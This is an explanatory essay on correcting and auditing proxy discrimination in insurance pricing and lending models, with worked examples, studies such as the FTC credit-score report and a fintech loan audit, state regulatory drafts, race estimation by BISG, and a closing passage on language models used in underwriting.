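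*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) shows the same thing with an invented example from criminal justice, in which a model predicts whether defendants will miss a court date. In the example, 80% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants have a criminal record. A record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk in a race-blind model. Adding race to the training data lowers this to 54.1 points, so the proxy effect is 16.6 points. The correction narrows the gap in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants from 35 points (67% and 32%) to 27 points (64% and 37%).

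The correction also handles the cases that input screening could not. An aware model gives each of the two hundred minor facts a weight of zero and keeps mileage, which a strict screen would have thrown out. Nobody has to decide in advance which inputs are suspicious. Pope and Sydnor do sort inputs into socially acceptable, contentious and unacceptable ones, but Yang and Dobbie reject that scheme and correct every input, because inputs that seem acceptable may be highly correlated with race.

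### A formula for any model

Actuaries have a more general version. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues introduced the *discrimination-free price* in 2022, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates it. Let μ(x, a) be the expected cost of a customer with inputs x who belongs to group a. The price is

h(x) = Σ μ(x, a) P(a)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(a) is each group's share of all customers. A perfectly accurate blind model charges something very similar:

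μ(x) = Σ μ(x, a) P(a | x)

The two prices differ only in their weights. The blind price uses P(a | x), the probability that a customer with inputs x belongs to group a, so it depends on an inference about the customer's group. For a customer with the flag, the blind price is (700 × 0.8) + (500 × 0.2) = 660. Replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with the groups' overall shares gives (700 × 0.5) + (500 × 0.5) = 600.

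This method doesn't require a linear model. An insurer with a random forest or a neural network can run each customer through the model once for every value of A and average the results. If A has no effect on claims once the inputs are known, as in the odometer example, the two formulas give the same price, so no correction is needed.

A simulation in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, by Zhang, Liu and Shi, shows why the general version is useful. Smoking adds 100 to a customer's claims and being a woman adds 120, with a further 200 for women aged 20 to 40. Women make up 80% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers. These figures imply that an accurate blind model would charge a 50-year-old smoker 160 more than a non-smoker of the same age, and a 30-year-old smoker 260 more. The discrimination-free price adds 100 in both cases. A reviewer who looked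 only at the average effect of smoking would miss that the proxy effect is much larger for younger customers.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits Lindholm and colleagues with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination and proposes a different way to combine prices when there are several protected characteristics.

### Whether premiums still cover claims

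The corrected prices average $550, which equals the average cost because A adds the same $200 to everyone's cost. If that amount varied from person to person, the two averages could differ.

Suppose that customers with both A = 1 and the flag cost an extra $100 each, perhaps because the occupation is riskier for them. They make up 40% of the portfolio, so the average cost rises by $40 to $590. The formula now gives $650 with the flag and $500 without it, an average of $575, so the insurer loses $15 per customer. The formula averages as though the flag and A were unrelated, which understates how often the expensive combination occurs. In general, the shortfall is the interaction (here $100) times the covariance of X and A (here 0.15). In the smoking simulation, the extra cost for young women causes no shortfall because age and sex are unrelated there.

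The insurer could raise every price by 2.6%, or it could use weights other than the groups' actual shares, which Lindholm and colleagues allow for this purpose. A weight of 0.56 on A = 1 gives prices of $668 and $512, which cover the claims again. Either way, the choice of weights changes what customers pay, so it should be in the inference specification.

Yang and Dobbie's second method trains the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone, which amounts to an extreme choice of weights. They prefer this where records are less reliable for minorities, for example because biased policing has inflated criminal histories. An insurer might have a similar reason if its staff settled one group's claims less generously. In the simple version of the example, training on customers with A = 0 gives prices of $500 and $400. The insurer then has to add $100 to both to cover its claims,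 which brings the prices back to $600 and $500. When the example includes the $100 interaction, the choice of group matters more, because the flag adds $100 to the price under this method and $150 under the original formula.

### What can go wrong in training

Giving a model the protected characteristic, A, doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. If the other inputs already reveal A almost perfectly, ridge regression may spread A's effect over those inputs. Averaging over A would then remove only part of the proxy effect, though the insurer might believe it had removed all of it.

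Zhang, Liu and Shi avoid this problem by training a separate model for each group. The protected characteristic A is the same for everyone in a group, so no input can gain weight by acting as a proxy for it. But each model has fewer records to learn from, which could be serious for a small group.

Correction is harder when an input nearly determines the protected characteristic. To price a customer recorded as "husband", the formula requires the expected cost of a woman with that status, and the census data contain only one such woman. A model will still produce a number, but only by extrapolating from almost no evidence. Such inputs belong on the forbidden list even if the insurer plans to correct everything else.

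The correction also assumes that the target variable is unbiased. Prince and Schwarcz cite Altenburger and Ho, who applied the technique to food-safety inspections and cautioned against using it in every setting. If inspectors are harsher on some restaurants, the recorded violations are biased, and separating out the protected characteristic will not necessarily correct that bias.

### Training on a scrambled characteristic

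Many insurers don't have data on protected characteristics. Most US states bar insurers from collecting information about characteristics such as race, according to Prince and Schwarcz. In April 2025, Zhang, Liu and Shi proposed leaving this information with a trusted third party. The insurer sends over its inputs and claims, and the third party trains the models and returns the prices. Even the third party may hold only a privatised version of the protected characteristics, with deliberate errors.

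The errors come from randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Each record lists the customer's true group with probability π and a wrong group otherwise. If π is 0.9, one record in ten is false and nobody can tell which, so a record reveals little about any individual.

Ignoring these errors would undo much of the correction. With π at 0.9, a third party that treated the scrambled records as true would calculate prices of about $628 with the flag and $472 without it. The flag would therefore add $156, compared with $100 for its own effect and $220 under a blind model.

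But the third party knows the error rate, so it can correct for the errors on average. Of every 100 customers with the flag, 80 have A = 1, but the scrambled records show 74. Those 74 are 90% of the customers with A = 1 plus 10% of those with A = 0, and the other 26 are the rest. The third party can write these as two equations and solve them to get the 80. It can recover the $700 and $500 by doing the same arithmetic on total costs.

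Zhang, Liu and Shi build this reversal into training. With two groups and π at 0.9, each record has a weight of 1.125 in training the model for its recorded group and −0.125 in training the other group's model. The effects of false records then cancel out on average. At 0.7 the weights are 1.75 and −0.75, which magnify chance variation in the claims. At 0.5 the method fails because the recorded group is no more accurate than a random guess.

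The experiments follow this pattern. With 5,000 simulated customers, the estimated costs for each group became slightly worse as π fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and much worse at 0.7. The experiments also used 1,338 US health insurance records, with sex as the protected characteristic. Errors grew with the noise and shrank with more data, and first passing the inputs through a neural network made the method less sensitive to noise. These tests measure how well the models predict costs, but they don't directly measure how much proxy effect remains in the final prices.

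If nobody knows π, the third party can estimate it from customers whose group is certain from their other data. For example, the share of customers listed as "husband" who are recorded as men is an estimate of π. This makes the "husband" label useful here, even though it is too revealing to use in pricing. Underestimating π does more damage than overestimating it, and the estimates were too low at all three noise levels tested in the health insurance experiments. Zhang, Liu and Shi suggest erring on the high side.

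Zhang, Liu and Shi's guarantee assumes that errors in the protected characteristics are unrelated to the inputs and claims, which is true of deliberate scrambling. They also mention imputed characteristics as a source of noise, but an insurer that has only BISG estimates should not rely on the method to remove the effect of zip codes, for the same reason that it can't use those estimates to screen zip codes.

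The third party in their design also returns each group's predicted costs to the insurer. Prince and Schwarcz worry that a firm which learns how strongly a protected characteristic predicts costs may be tempted to discriminate on purpose. The insurer doesn't need those predictions to charge the corrected prices, so the contract could limit the third party to returning prices.

### Choosing among models that predict equally well

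A firm that can't train on the protected characteristic may still be able to choose between blind models. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described a common problem they called *underspecification*, in which the training data and the accuracy score don't single out one model. They trained models that differed only in details such as the random starting values. The models scored about equally on held-out data but behaved differently under new conditions. The paper was mainly about reliability, but models with equal scores can also treat groups differently.

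In the insurance example, models that set different prices can predict actual claims almost equally well, because actual claims are far noisier than expected costs. If individual claims scatter around their expected values by about $1,000, the typical error in predicting them is $1,003 for the blind model and $1,005 for the corrected one. An insurer would need a very large test set to notice the difference, even though every customer's price differs by $60 between the two models. A smaller correction adds even less error. Cutting the flag's weight from $220 to $200 reduces the gap between the groups by 9%, from $132 to $120, and raises the typical error in expected cost from $80 to $80.60, though each further cut of the same size adds more error than the last.

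Where US law still allows disparate-impact claims, the search for a less discriminatory alternative depends on there being several models that perform about equally well. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, considers the case easy when two models achieve the same result and one does so by more equitable means. When results are comparable but not identical, he suggests that lawmakers develop caps on permissible proxy power as courts and developers gain experience. He would require plaintiffs to produce the better model, provided that they can get testing data. That condition matters a great deal because a rejected applicant has no records to train on, whereas a lender can train hundreds of variants on its own.

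Recent evidence suggests that the alternatives often require little sacrifice. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the baseline models used sensitive attributes. Alcarva measured disparity with the disparate-impact ratio, which is the rate of favourable decisions for a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group divided by the rate for other applicants.

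| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network predicted better than the simple regression but produced worse outcomes for the group. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are correct. The model trained this way was more accurate than the simple regression and had less disparity. Reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others, did slightly better on disparity, with a ratio of 0.85, but lowered AUC by 0.011.

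These are large improvements, but the ratio doesn't measure proxies. For mortgages, Fuster and colleagues distinguished between inferences about group membership and a closer fit to legitimate inputs. Alcarva's figures don't make that distinction, and neither do the remedies. Standard reweighing weights the records so that group and default are statistically unrelated, whatever the reason for the original link.

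In the first version of the example lender, the correct weight for a low credit score is 8 percentage points. In the second version it is 6, and the blind model's other 2 points come from race. Standard reweighing produces a weight of about 7.4 in both, which removes legitimate information from the first lender's model and leaves most of the proxy effect in the second's.

The insurer would do better to weight each record by P(a) / P(a | x). Group and inputs then become unrelated in the training data, and an ordinary blind model trained on those records produces the discrimination-free price. In the insurance example, customers with the flag get a weight of 0.625 if A = 1 and 2.5 if A = 0, and their weighted average cost is $600. If a firm's specification limits inference, its search for alternative models should likewise rank candidates by how far their prices depart from the discrimination-free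 price. Ranking by the gap between groups would favour a model that had dropped mileage.

### The legal objection and the replies

All of these methods use protected data at some stage, and the correction uses them in training. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that US courts will probably regard such techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". They point to university admissions cases that required individualised consideration and barred formal numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. The Supreme Court has since ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), which makes their warning more serious.

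Those cases arose under the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts governments. Private lenders and insurers are mainly subject to statutes such as ECOA. But if a law required the correction, Prince and Schwarcz foresee a constitutional challenge arguing that the government was forcing private firms to discriminate.

Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* traces the conflict to two principles in discrimination law. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently by race, and courts often read it as requiring decisions to be blind to race. Anti-subordination aims to dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering race. A strict reading of anti-classification could allow a biased model because it ignores race, and forbid using race to correct the bias. HUD came close to this position in 2019, when it proposed to protect housing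 algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close substitutes for them. It dropped the provision from the final rule in 2020.

Yang and Dobbie reply that the law should distinguish between estimating a model and applying it. Their corrected model uses race to estimate the weights but assigns everyone the same value for race when making predictions, so two people who differ only in race get the same prediction. They argue that this is closer to the purpose of equal protection than a model that excludes race but penalises people through inputs correlated with it. When they tested their two methods on New York City's pretrial system, both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms. As of 2020 they knew of nobody using either method, which they attributed to the formal ban on using protected characteristics.

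The insurer still changes its prices after looking at A, and an opponent could object to that. Customers with the flag pay $60 less than under the blind model and the others pay $60 more, which benefits the group with A = 1 on average. But the correction doesn't aim at that result, and it is hard to describe as a preference for one group because it can move prices in either direction. If A lowered costs by $200 instead of raising them, the blind model would give the flag a weight of −20, the correction would raise it to 100, and customers with A = 1 would pay more on average.

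Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups is more open to legal challenge, because the firm selects that model for its effect on a particular group. Under the 2026 version of Regulation B, that purpose could itself count against a lender, which is another reason to rank models by proxy effect.

Xiang's own reply relies on causation. US statutes define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected characteristic, and *Inclusive Communities* required a robust causal link between a policy and its unequal results. On this view, using race to cancel its causal influence on a decision differs from using race to make the decision. The argument fits the language of the law well, but few firms could show which relationships in their data are causal, as they would need to do to rely on it.

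Some objections would remain even if courts accepted the method. Prince and Schwarcz note that recording people's race or health to measure its effect could itself be demeaning, and that regulators may lack the expertise to confirm that a firm did the calculation honestly. The car insurer would also have to amend its own specification, which allows A for testing only. In the new entry, it would need to state who may train on A, which weights the pricing software receives, and that those weights are the same for every customer.

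## Auditing the finished model

However an insurer trains its model, somebody has to check whether the finished prices comply with the inference specification. The available records limit what an auditor can learn. The coefficient-shift test needs the most data: each customer's inputs, claims and protected characteristic. An auditor can predict the characteristic from the inputs without claims data, and can compare profits between groups without seeing the inputs. Datta and colleagues propose a search inside the model, which also requires the model's code. All of these tests need data on the protected characteristic, which many lenders and insurers don't have.

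### Adding the characteristic to the regression

The omitted-variable test is also called the coefficient-shift test. In it, adding A to the regression on claims reduces the occupation flag's weight from 220 to 100.

At Congress's request, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this test to the scores that car insurers calculate from customers' credit reports. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used records from 2000 and 2001. Five insurers with 27% of the market supplied the records, according to insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores*.

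The FTC first checked whether scores predicted claims among customers of the same race, since a score that was only a proxy for race would not. Higher scores went with lower claims within every racial and ethnic group, although the small number of minority customers made the pattern uneven.

The FTC then checked whether race had any predictive value that the scores could pick up. After accounting for other risk factors, insurers paid out 48% more on African American customers than on non-Hispanic white customers for bodily injury, 43% more for collisions and 63% more under comprehensive cover, which includes theft. For Hispanic customers the figures were 25%, 33% and 45%. For damage to other people's property, only Asian customers had significantly higher claims. Their scores were much like everyone else's, so a score could not stand in for being Asian. In the terms of the earlier derivation,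 q was close to zero.

Finally, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the regression. The table compares the lowest-scoring tenth of customers with the highest-scoring tenth.

| Type of cover | Relative risk without controls | Relative risk with controls | Share of extra risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

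For property damage, the controls slightly increased the estimated risk of the lowest scorers, whereas a proxy effect would have lowered it. The occupation flag, by comparison, loses 55% of its weight.

The figure for comprehensive cover is the least reliable because the FTC had no good measure of how theft varies between places. Race in its regression may therefore have partly stood in for neighbourhood. A coefficient-shift test treats any change in the coefficients after race is added to the regression as an effect of race, which is correct only if the other controls are good.

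The FTC also calculated that the scores raised average predicted risk by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. The increases were 8.9% and 3.5% when the score's weights came from the regression that included race. The proxy effect was therefore 1.1 percentage points for African Americans and 0.7 for Hispanics, and most of the increase had another source. Three of the four other rating factors that the FTC could test had proxy effects of roughly similar proportions. For example, its measure of geographic risk raised African Americans' predicted risk by 5.4% without the controls and 4.7% with them.

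Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the FTC's report because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", a problem that no choice of regression can fix. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), accused the FTC of playing down its own findings on racial impact. Her complaint is more about unequal outcomes than proxies, and the FTC's figures support it, since the scores still raised African Americans' predicted risk by 8.9% after the correction. The FTC also conceded that nobody had clearly established why the scores predict claims.

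The FTC's attempts to build a fairer score support the same conclusion. From 180 credit variables, the FTC chose the fifteen that best predicted claims. When it chose again with controls for race, ethnicity and income, only two of the fifteen changed. Training on white customers alone changed eight, but the replacements measured similar things, such as missed payments and heavy debts. Both new scores predicted claims about as well as the original and left the racial differences almost as large. If those differences had mainly been a proxy effect, both methods should have narrowed them.

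The FTC built a third score from variables that revealed little about race, and it narrowed the differences between racial groups. The share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores fell from 27% to 14%. But this score left out missed payments and predicted claims much less accurately. The FTC found no score that reduced the differences without losing accuracy, though it did not rule out that one existed.

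### One insurer's scores and income

Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016) asked the same question about income in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?* They followed households that had bought both car and home policies from one US insurer. Prince and Schwarcz cite the study, which was published in a journal in 2017, as a case where a suspected proxy turned out not to be one.

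Insurers rarely record a driver's income, so the researchers estimated it from the insured value of each household's dwelling, taken from its home policy, and from the median income of the census tract. With either measure, the insurance score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of car insurance claims.

This is unsurprising, because the FTC found that, after accounting for other risk factors, claims differed much less between neighbourhoods of different income than between racial groups. A score could therefore gain little predictive power by acting as a proxy for income. The main exception was comprehensive cover, where customers in low-income neighbourhoods posed a 16% higher risk.

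The sample probably left out many of the poorest drivers, because renters have no dwelling to insure.

### Colorado's draft and New York's letter

Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft rule on 28 September 2023 that would make this kind of testing an annual duty. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed Algorithm and Predictive Model Quantitative Testing Regulation* applies to all life insurers authorised in the state. As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, and Huang and Hooker describe it, an insurer would:

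1. estimate each applicant's race from name and address;
2. fit approvals and premiums to estimated race, controlling only for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use;
3. stop if no racial difference is statistically significant, or if the significant ones are below 5 percentage points for approvals and 5% of the average premium;
4. otherwise fit the outcomes to all the underwriting inputs, with and without race, and treat any non-traditional input whose weight shifts as a possible source of unfair discrimination.

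The last step in Colorado's draft is the FTC's test, except that it fits the insurer's own decisions rather than claims. If the car insurer followed the draft, it would find that its two groups' average prices differ by $132, or 24% of the overall average, and go on to the fourth step. Adding A there would change nothing, because the blind price depends only on the flag. The procedure would therefore clear the flag, even though the flag causes the racial difference in prices.

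Using claims, as the FTC did, would fix this, but that is hard to do for life insurance because most claims on a new policy are decades away.

The corrected prices would also fail the third step, even though they contain no proxy effect, because the $60 difference that remains between the groups is 11% of the average. The draft's early steps limit unequal outcomes, whatever their source.

Colorado has not adopted the draft. Its regulator issued a bulletin in October 2024 that excused life insurers from describing their testing in annual reports, and reissued it on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers, and each type of insurer is excused until the state adopts testing rules for that line of business. The governance rules still apply.

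The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version on 17 June 2024, as Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) notes. It would give insurers more choice over controls and outcomes. It would also control for the model's output, so the test would measure only racial differences that the output doesn't already contain. For prices, this comes close to checking whether the insurer charged the price its model produced. The blind car insurer would pass because its whole proxy effect is inside the output.

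New York's regulator gives insurers more discretion. In its Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, it encourages quantitative assessments without prescribing a method. It doesn't expect insurers to collect more data on protected characteristics, but they may infer group membership by accepted statistical methods. In a draft of January 2024, which Huang and Hooker analyse, the regulator listed measures such as the adverse impact ratio (one group's approval rate divided by another's) and asked insurers to find the "drivers of disparity".

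Huang and Hooker point out that New York doesn't specify whether insurers should compare raw outcomes or outcomes after controlling for rating factors. This choice can determine the result. The blind car insurer has a raw difference of $132, but the difference is zero after controlling for the occupation flag. Any insurer that controls for every input its model uses would also get zero. A useful rule has to name the permitted controls in advance and give a reason for each.

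### How certain a result is

Auditors also need to know whether a difference could be due to chance. Ordinary regression formulas assume that outcomes contain random noise, as claims do, but prices usually don't, because the same customer always gets the same quote from the same model. Huang and Hooker show that the ordinary formulas can overstate or understate the uncertainty in this case. When they measured how premiums differ between zip codes, the correct uncertainty ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary figure, depending on the insurer.

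The coefficient-shift test needed a bigger correction. With it, Huang and Hooker found a significant shift for all 34 Illinois car insurers, while the usual formula found a significant shift for none of them. They used quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry, across 923 zip codes. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for average claim costs in each zip code. For Farmers Automobile, the weight on this figure shifted by 22% when they added a flag for mostly non-white zip codes. That shift was about one standard error under the usual formula, which could easily be chance, but more than twelve under the corrected formula.

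The FTC had instead refitted its models on 500 random resamples of the data and measured the uncertainty of the shift itself, which should capture the link between the two regressions.

A shift that isn't due to chance may still have a legitimate cause. Huang and Hooker controlled only for the state's risk figure and an indicator for Chicago, and on average their main regression explained less than half of the variation in an insurer's prices. The insurance industry had already objected that the state's figure is a poor substitute for each company's own data on risk. Sixteen of the insurers had shifts of at least 10%, a threshold that Huang and Hooker describe as a matter of judgment.

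Huang and Hooker also propose reversing the burden of proof through equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. A firm would pass only if it could show that the price difference between groups is within a permitted margin. Suppose a small insurer estimates that minority customers pay 8% more, give or take 10 percentage points. It would pass under Colorado's draft because the difference isn't statistically significant. Under equivalence testing, it would get a verdict of "insufficient information" and have to collect more data. None of the 34 insurers passed an equivalence test with margins of 5% of the average premium and a price ratio of 0.80.

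This seems the better rule for a specification, because otherwise an insurer could pass by keeping too few records. The insurer should also choose the test, the controls and the margin before looking at the results.

### Predicting the characteristic from the inputs

An auditor without claims data can train a second model to predict A from the pricing model's inputs. Du Preez and colleagues (2024) proposed this test for insurance, and Gillis used it on mortgage applications to predict age and marital status. Huang and Hooker note that the test depends less on the form of the pricing model than a coefficient-shift test does, but supports a weaker conclusion. It measures q, how much the inputs reveal about A, but can't measure c, how much A would add to the prediction of claims.

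The test is therefore most informative when the second model fails. If the data don't reveal A, no input can stand in for it, as with the FTC's finding on Asian customers' scores. Success proves only that a proxy is possible. For example, adding the odometer readings removes the proxy effect, yet it raises the share of customers whose A an auditor can guess correctly from 80% to 90%.

Predicting A from the prices instead of the inputs doesn't solve the problem. The blind prices of $660 and $440 predict A correctly for 80% of customers, and so do the corrected prices of $600 and $500, because both pairs show only who has the flag.

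### An audit of 79,251 loans

Outcome tests compare what a lender or insurer predicted or charged with what happened later. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports one on a US online platform that offers unsecured personal loans. Software makes all the platform's approval and pricing decisions without using race or gender.

One test comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged that group.

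Default rates would be a worse guide than returns to whether a lender treats groups alike. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and lends to everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Interest rates that reflect risk should even out the returns.

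Coots and colleagues had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. They estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. They then pooled each group's payments and calculated the annual rate of return:

| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By Becker's test, the platform had undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk, compared with other groups.

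Coots and colleagues considered several explanations for the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, and its targets for these two groups were among the highest, so it does not seem to have accepted lower returns because it considered them safer. Its losses on these groups were also among the highest. If it had priced risk accurately, their loans should have been slightly more profitable than the rest.

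Another possibility was that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only the better offers. Coots and colleagues used a second dataset, of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, to estimate returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same differences. This estimate involves some extrapolation, because only accepted loans have repayment records.

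Coots and colleagues favour miscalibration as the explanation, meaning that predicted and actual default rates differ within a group. The platform withheld its risk scores but supplied all the inputs behind them, so the researchers trained their own blind model. It clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers default and slightly overestimated how often women do. Its predictions were about right for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, and for men.

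The platform's actual interest rates support this. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. A regulator could compare default rates this way without access to the model.

Coots and colleagues then trained an aware model, which used race and gender and corrected the errors for every group. If the platform had used it, approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and half a point for men, and risen by about 1 point for other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and hardly changed for anyone else. The platform couldn't legally use this model, because using race or gender to price a loan is disparate treatment.

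The aware model was barely more accurate overall, with an AUC of 0.667 against 0.665 for the other model. An auditor who compared only their accuracy would have seen no reason to look further.

### Whom a blind model harms

In this audit, women paid too much for their risk because the model gave too little weight to their gender. Black borrowers paid too little for theirs, meaning that their rates were low relative to how often they defaulted, not necessarily low overall. These results differ from the usual worry about proxies, which is that a blind model will harm women and Black borrowers by inferring their gender or race.

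The car insurer's prices show how this can happen in a model that does contain a proxy. Customers with A = 1 cost $680 on average. An aware model would charge them that amount, the blind model charges them $616, and the corrected model charges them $580. The blind model therefore undercharges them relative to their costs, as the platform did with Black borrowers, even though its proxy effect adds $36 to their price. Blindness harms these customers if the alternative is the corrected model, but not if the alternative is the aware model.

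The effects reverse for a group with lower risk. If a lender's inputs partly reveal which applicants are women, and women default less, the proxy effect lowers women's predicted risk. Removing it would raise their rates and make their loans even more overpriced.

Coots and colleagues did not measure proxy effects, so nobody can tell from their audit how much of the platform's pricing depends on inferring race. Their results do show that any such inference was incomplete, because a model that had fully reconstructed race would have predicted Black borrowers' defaults correctly on average.

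The next table applies each test to three versions of the car insurer's model. None of them receives A when it sets a price.

| Test | Blind model | Corrected model | Blind model with mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups' average prices | $132 | $60 | $260 |
| Proxy effect in the flag's weight, from claims | $120 | $0 | $0 |
| Shift in the flag's weight, from prices | $0 | $0 | $0 |
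| Customers whose A the inputs reveal | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Average profit on customers with A = 1 | −$64 | −$100 | $0 |
| Average profit on customers with A = 0 | $64 | $100 | $0 |

Becker's test ranks the corrected model below the blind one, even though only the corrected model has no proxy effect. Averaging out A deliberately ignores a real difference in costs, which makes profits unequal. An insurer whose specification forbids any use of A therefore can't treat equal profits as evidence of compliance and has to use the second row instead.

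The profit test suits someone who thinks that people of equal risk should pay equal prices. It is also the easiest test for an outsider to run, because it requires only payment records and the borrowers' groups. Mileage satisfies both standards here, but Coots and colleagues doubt that lenders can easily find such an input. They suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much help family and friends can give them in a crisis, which no application form records. Prince and Schwarcz would call this an opaque case.

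The test can also miss discrimination in refusals, because a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly, and still show normal profits. One platform also doesn't represent the whole market, though Coots and colleagues cite other research in which consumer credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk and subprime scores overestimated women's.

### When the auditor has to guess race

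US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires them to. Auditors of other loans, and of most insurance, estimate it with BISG. The method combines how common each race is among people with a given surname and how each race is spread across the country:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

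Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and that a neighbourhood contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white people and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black people. The probability that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is therefore 1.6/2.2, or 73%. BIFSG, the version in Colorado's draft, also multiplies by how common the person's first name is within each race. If the first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the probability falls to 57%.

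The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for instance when relatives with the same surname live near each other. Federal regulators relied on such estimates in a series of cases that began with the car lender Ally in 2013, and Republican staff in Congress called the method "junk science".

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, giving each voter the most probable label. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black, and 86% of those it labelled white had described themselves as white. But the method also labelled nearly a third of the Black voters as white, about 140,000 of 434,000.

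Mistakes like these mix the groups, which shrinks the differences between them. Suppose the car insurer's estimates of A are right for 90% of each group, with errors unrelated to anything else. The difference in average prices then appears to be $106 instead of $132. The errors distort the coefficient-shift test more. The flag's weight falls only to about 156, as it did with the scrambled records used in training, so an auditor would report a proxy effect of $64 and miss almost half of the true effect.

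Real errors are not so evenly spread. Xin and colleagues matched each voter with the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. By self-reported race, Black voters' monthly premiums were $2.66 higher than white voters'. Evenly spread errors would have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42. The estimate exaggerated the gap by more than a quarter, and still did so after controls for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

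Location explains much of this. BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live. For every 100 Black voters a zip code had beyond the number implied by the statewide share, the method overcounted Black voters by about 22. Its labels therefore partly reflect neighbourhood, which also affects premiums. The North Carolina data probably overstate the problem, because premiums in that dataset vary only by zip code, age and sex. But many real insurers also price by location, and earlier studies of mortgages and other loans have found errors in both directions.

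The same weakness affects the fintech audit. Coots and colleagues' aware model used racial probabilities calculated from surnames and addresses instead of borrowers' actual race, so some of what it learned about Black borrowers may apply to people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. They obtained similar results when they assigned each borrower the single most likely race, but this doesn't remove errors linked to location. Their finding on women avoids this particular problem because it relies on first names.

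Statisticians have proposed better ways to use estimates of race. Kallus and colleagues (2022) calculate the range of disparities consistent with the data, because estimated race alone generally can't determine a single figure. McCartan and colleagues (2025) correct for errors in the estimates, assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Xin and colleagues also recommend having a trusted third party run the tests, much as Zhang, Liu and Shi propose for training.

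The car insurer's specification lets testers use A for customers who answer a voluntary survey. If the survey confirms that estimates of A for the other customers are right 90% of the time in both groups, and that the errors are unrelated to price, the insurer can divide the $106 by 0.8 to recover the true difference. If the errors vary by zip code, it would do better to check that the survey respondents resemble the customers who didn't answer, then audit the respondents alone and accept a wider margin of error.

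## Limiting what language models infer from applications

Most of the audits above assume that a firm trained the model on its own records, with each fact about a customer in a separate column. Some lenders and insurers now use large language models for part of the work. These models learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing, and they can use material that a conventional credit model can't, such as a borrower's letter about a missed payment. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models usually do worse than established models on tables of numbers. Several researchers therefore suggest having the language model extract facts from text for a conventional model to use.

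A model trained on a lender's own loans is unlikely to use a proxy that doesn't help predict default on them. A language model not trained on those loans gets its associations from other people's writing, so it may mark down applicants from a certain neighbourhood even if they repay as reliably as everyone else.

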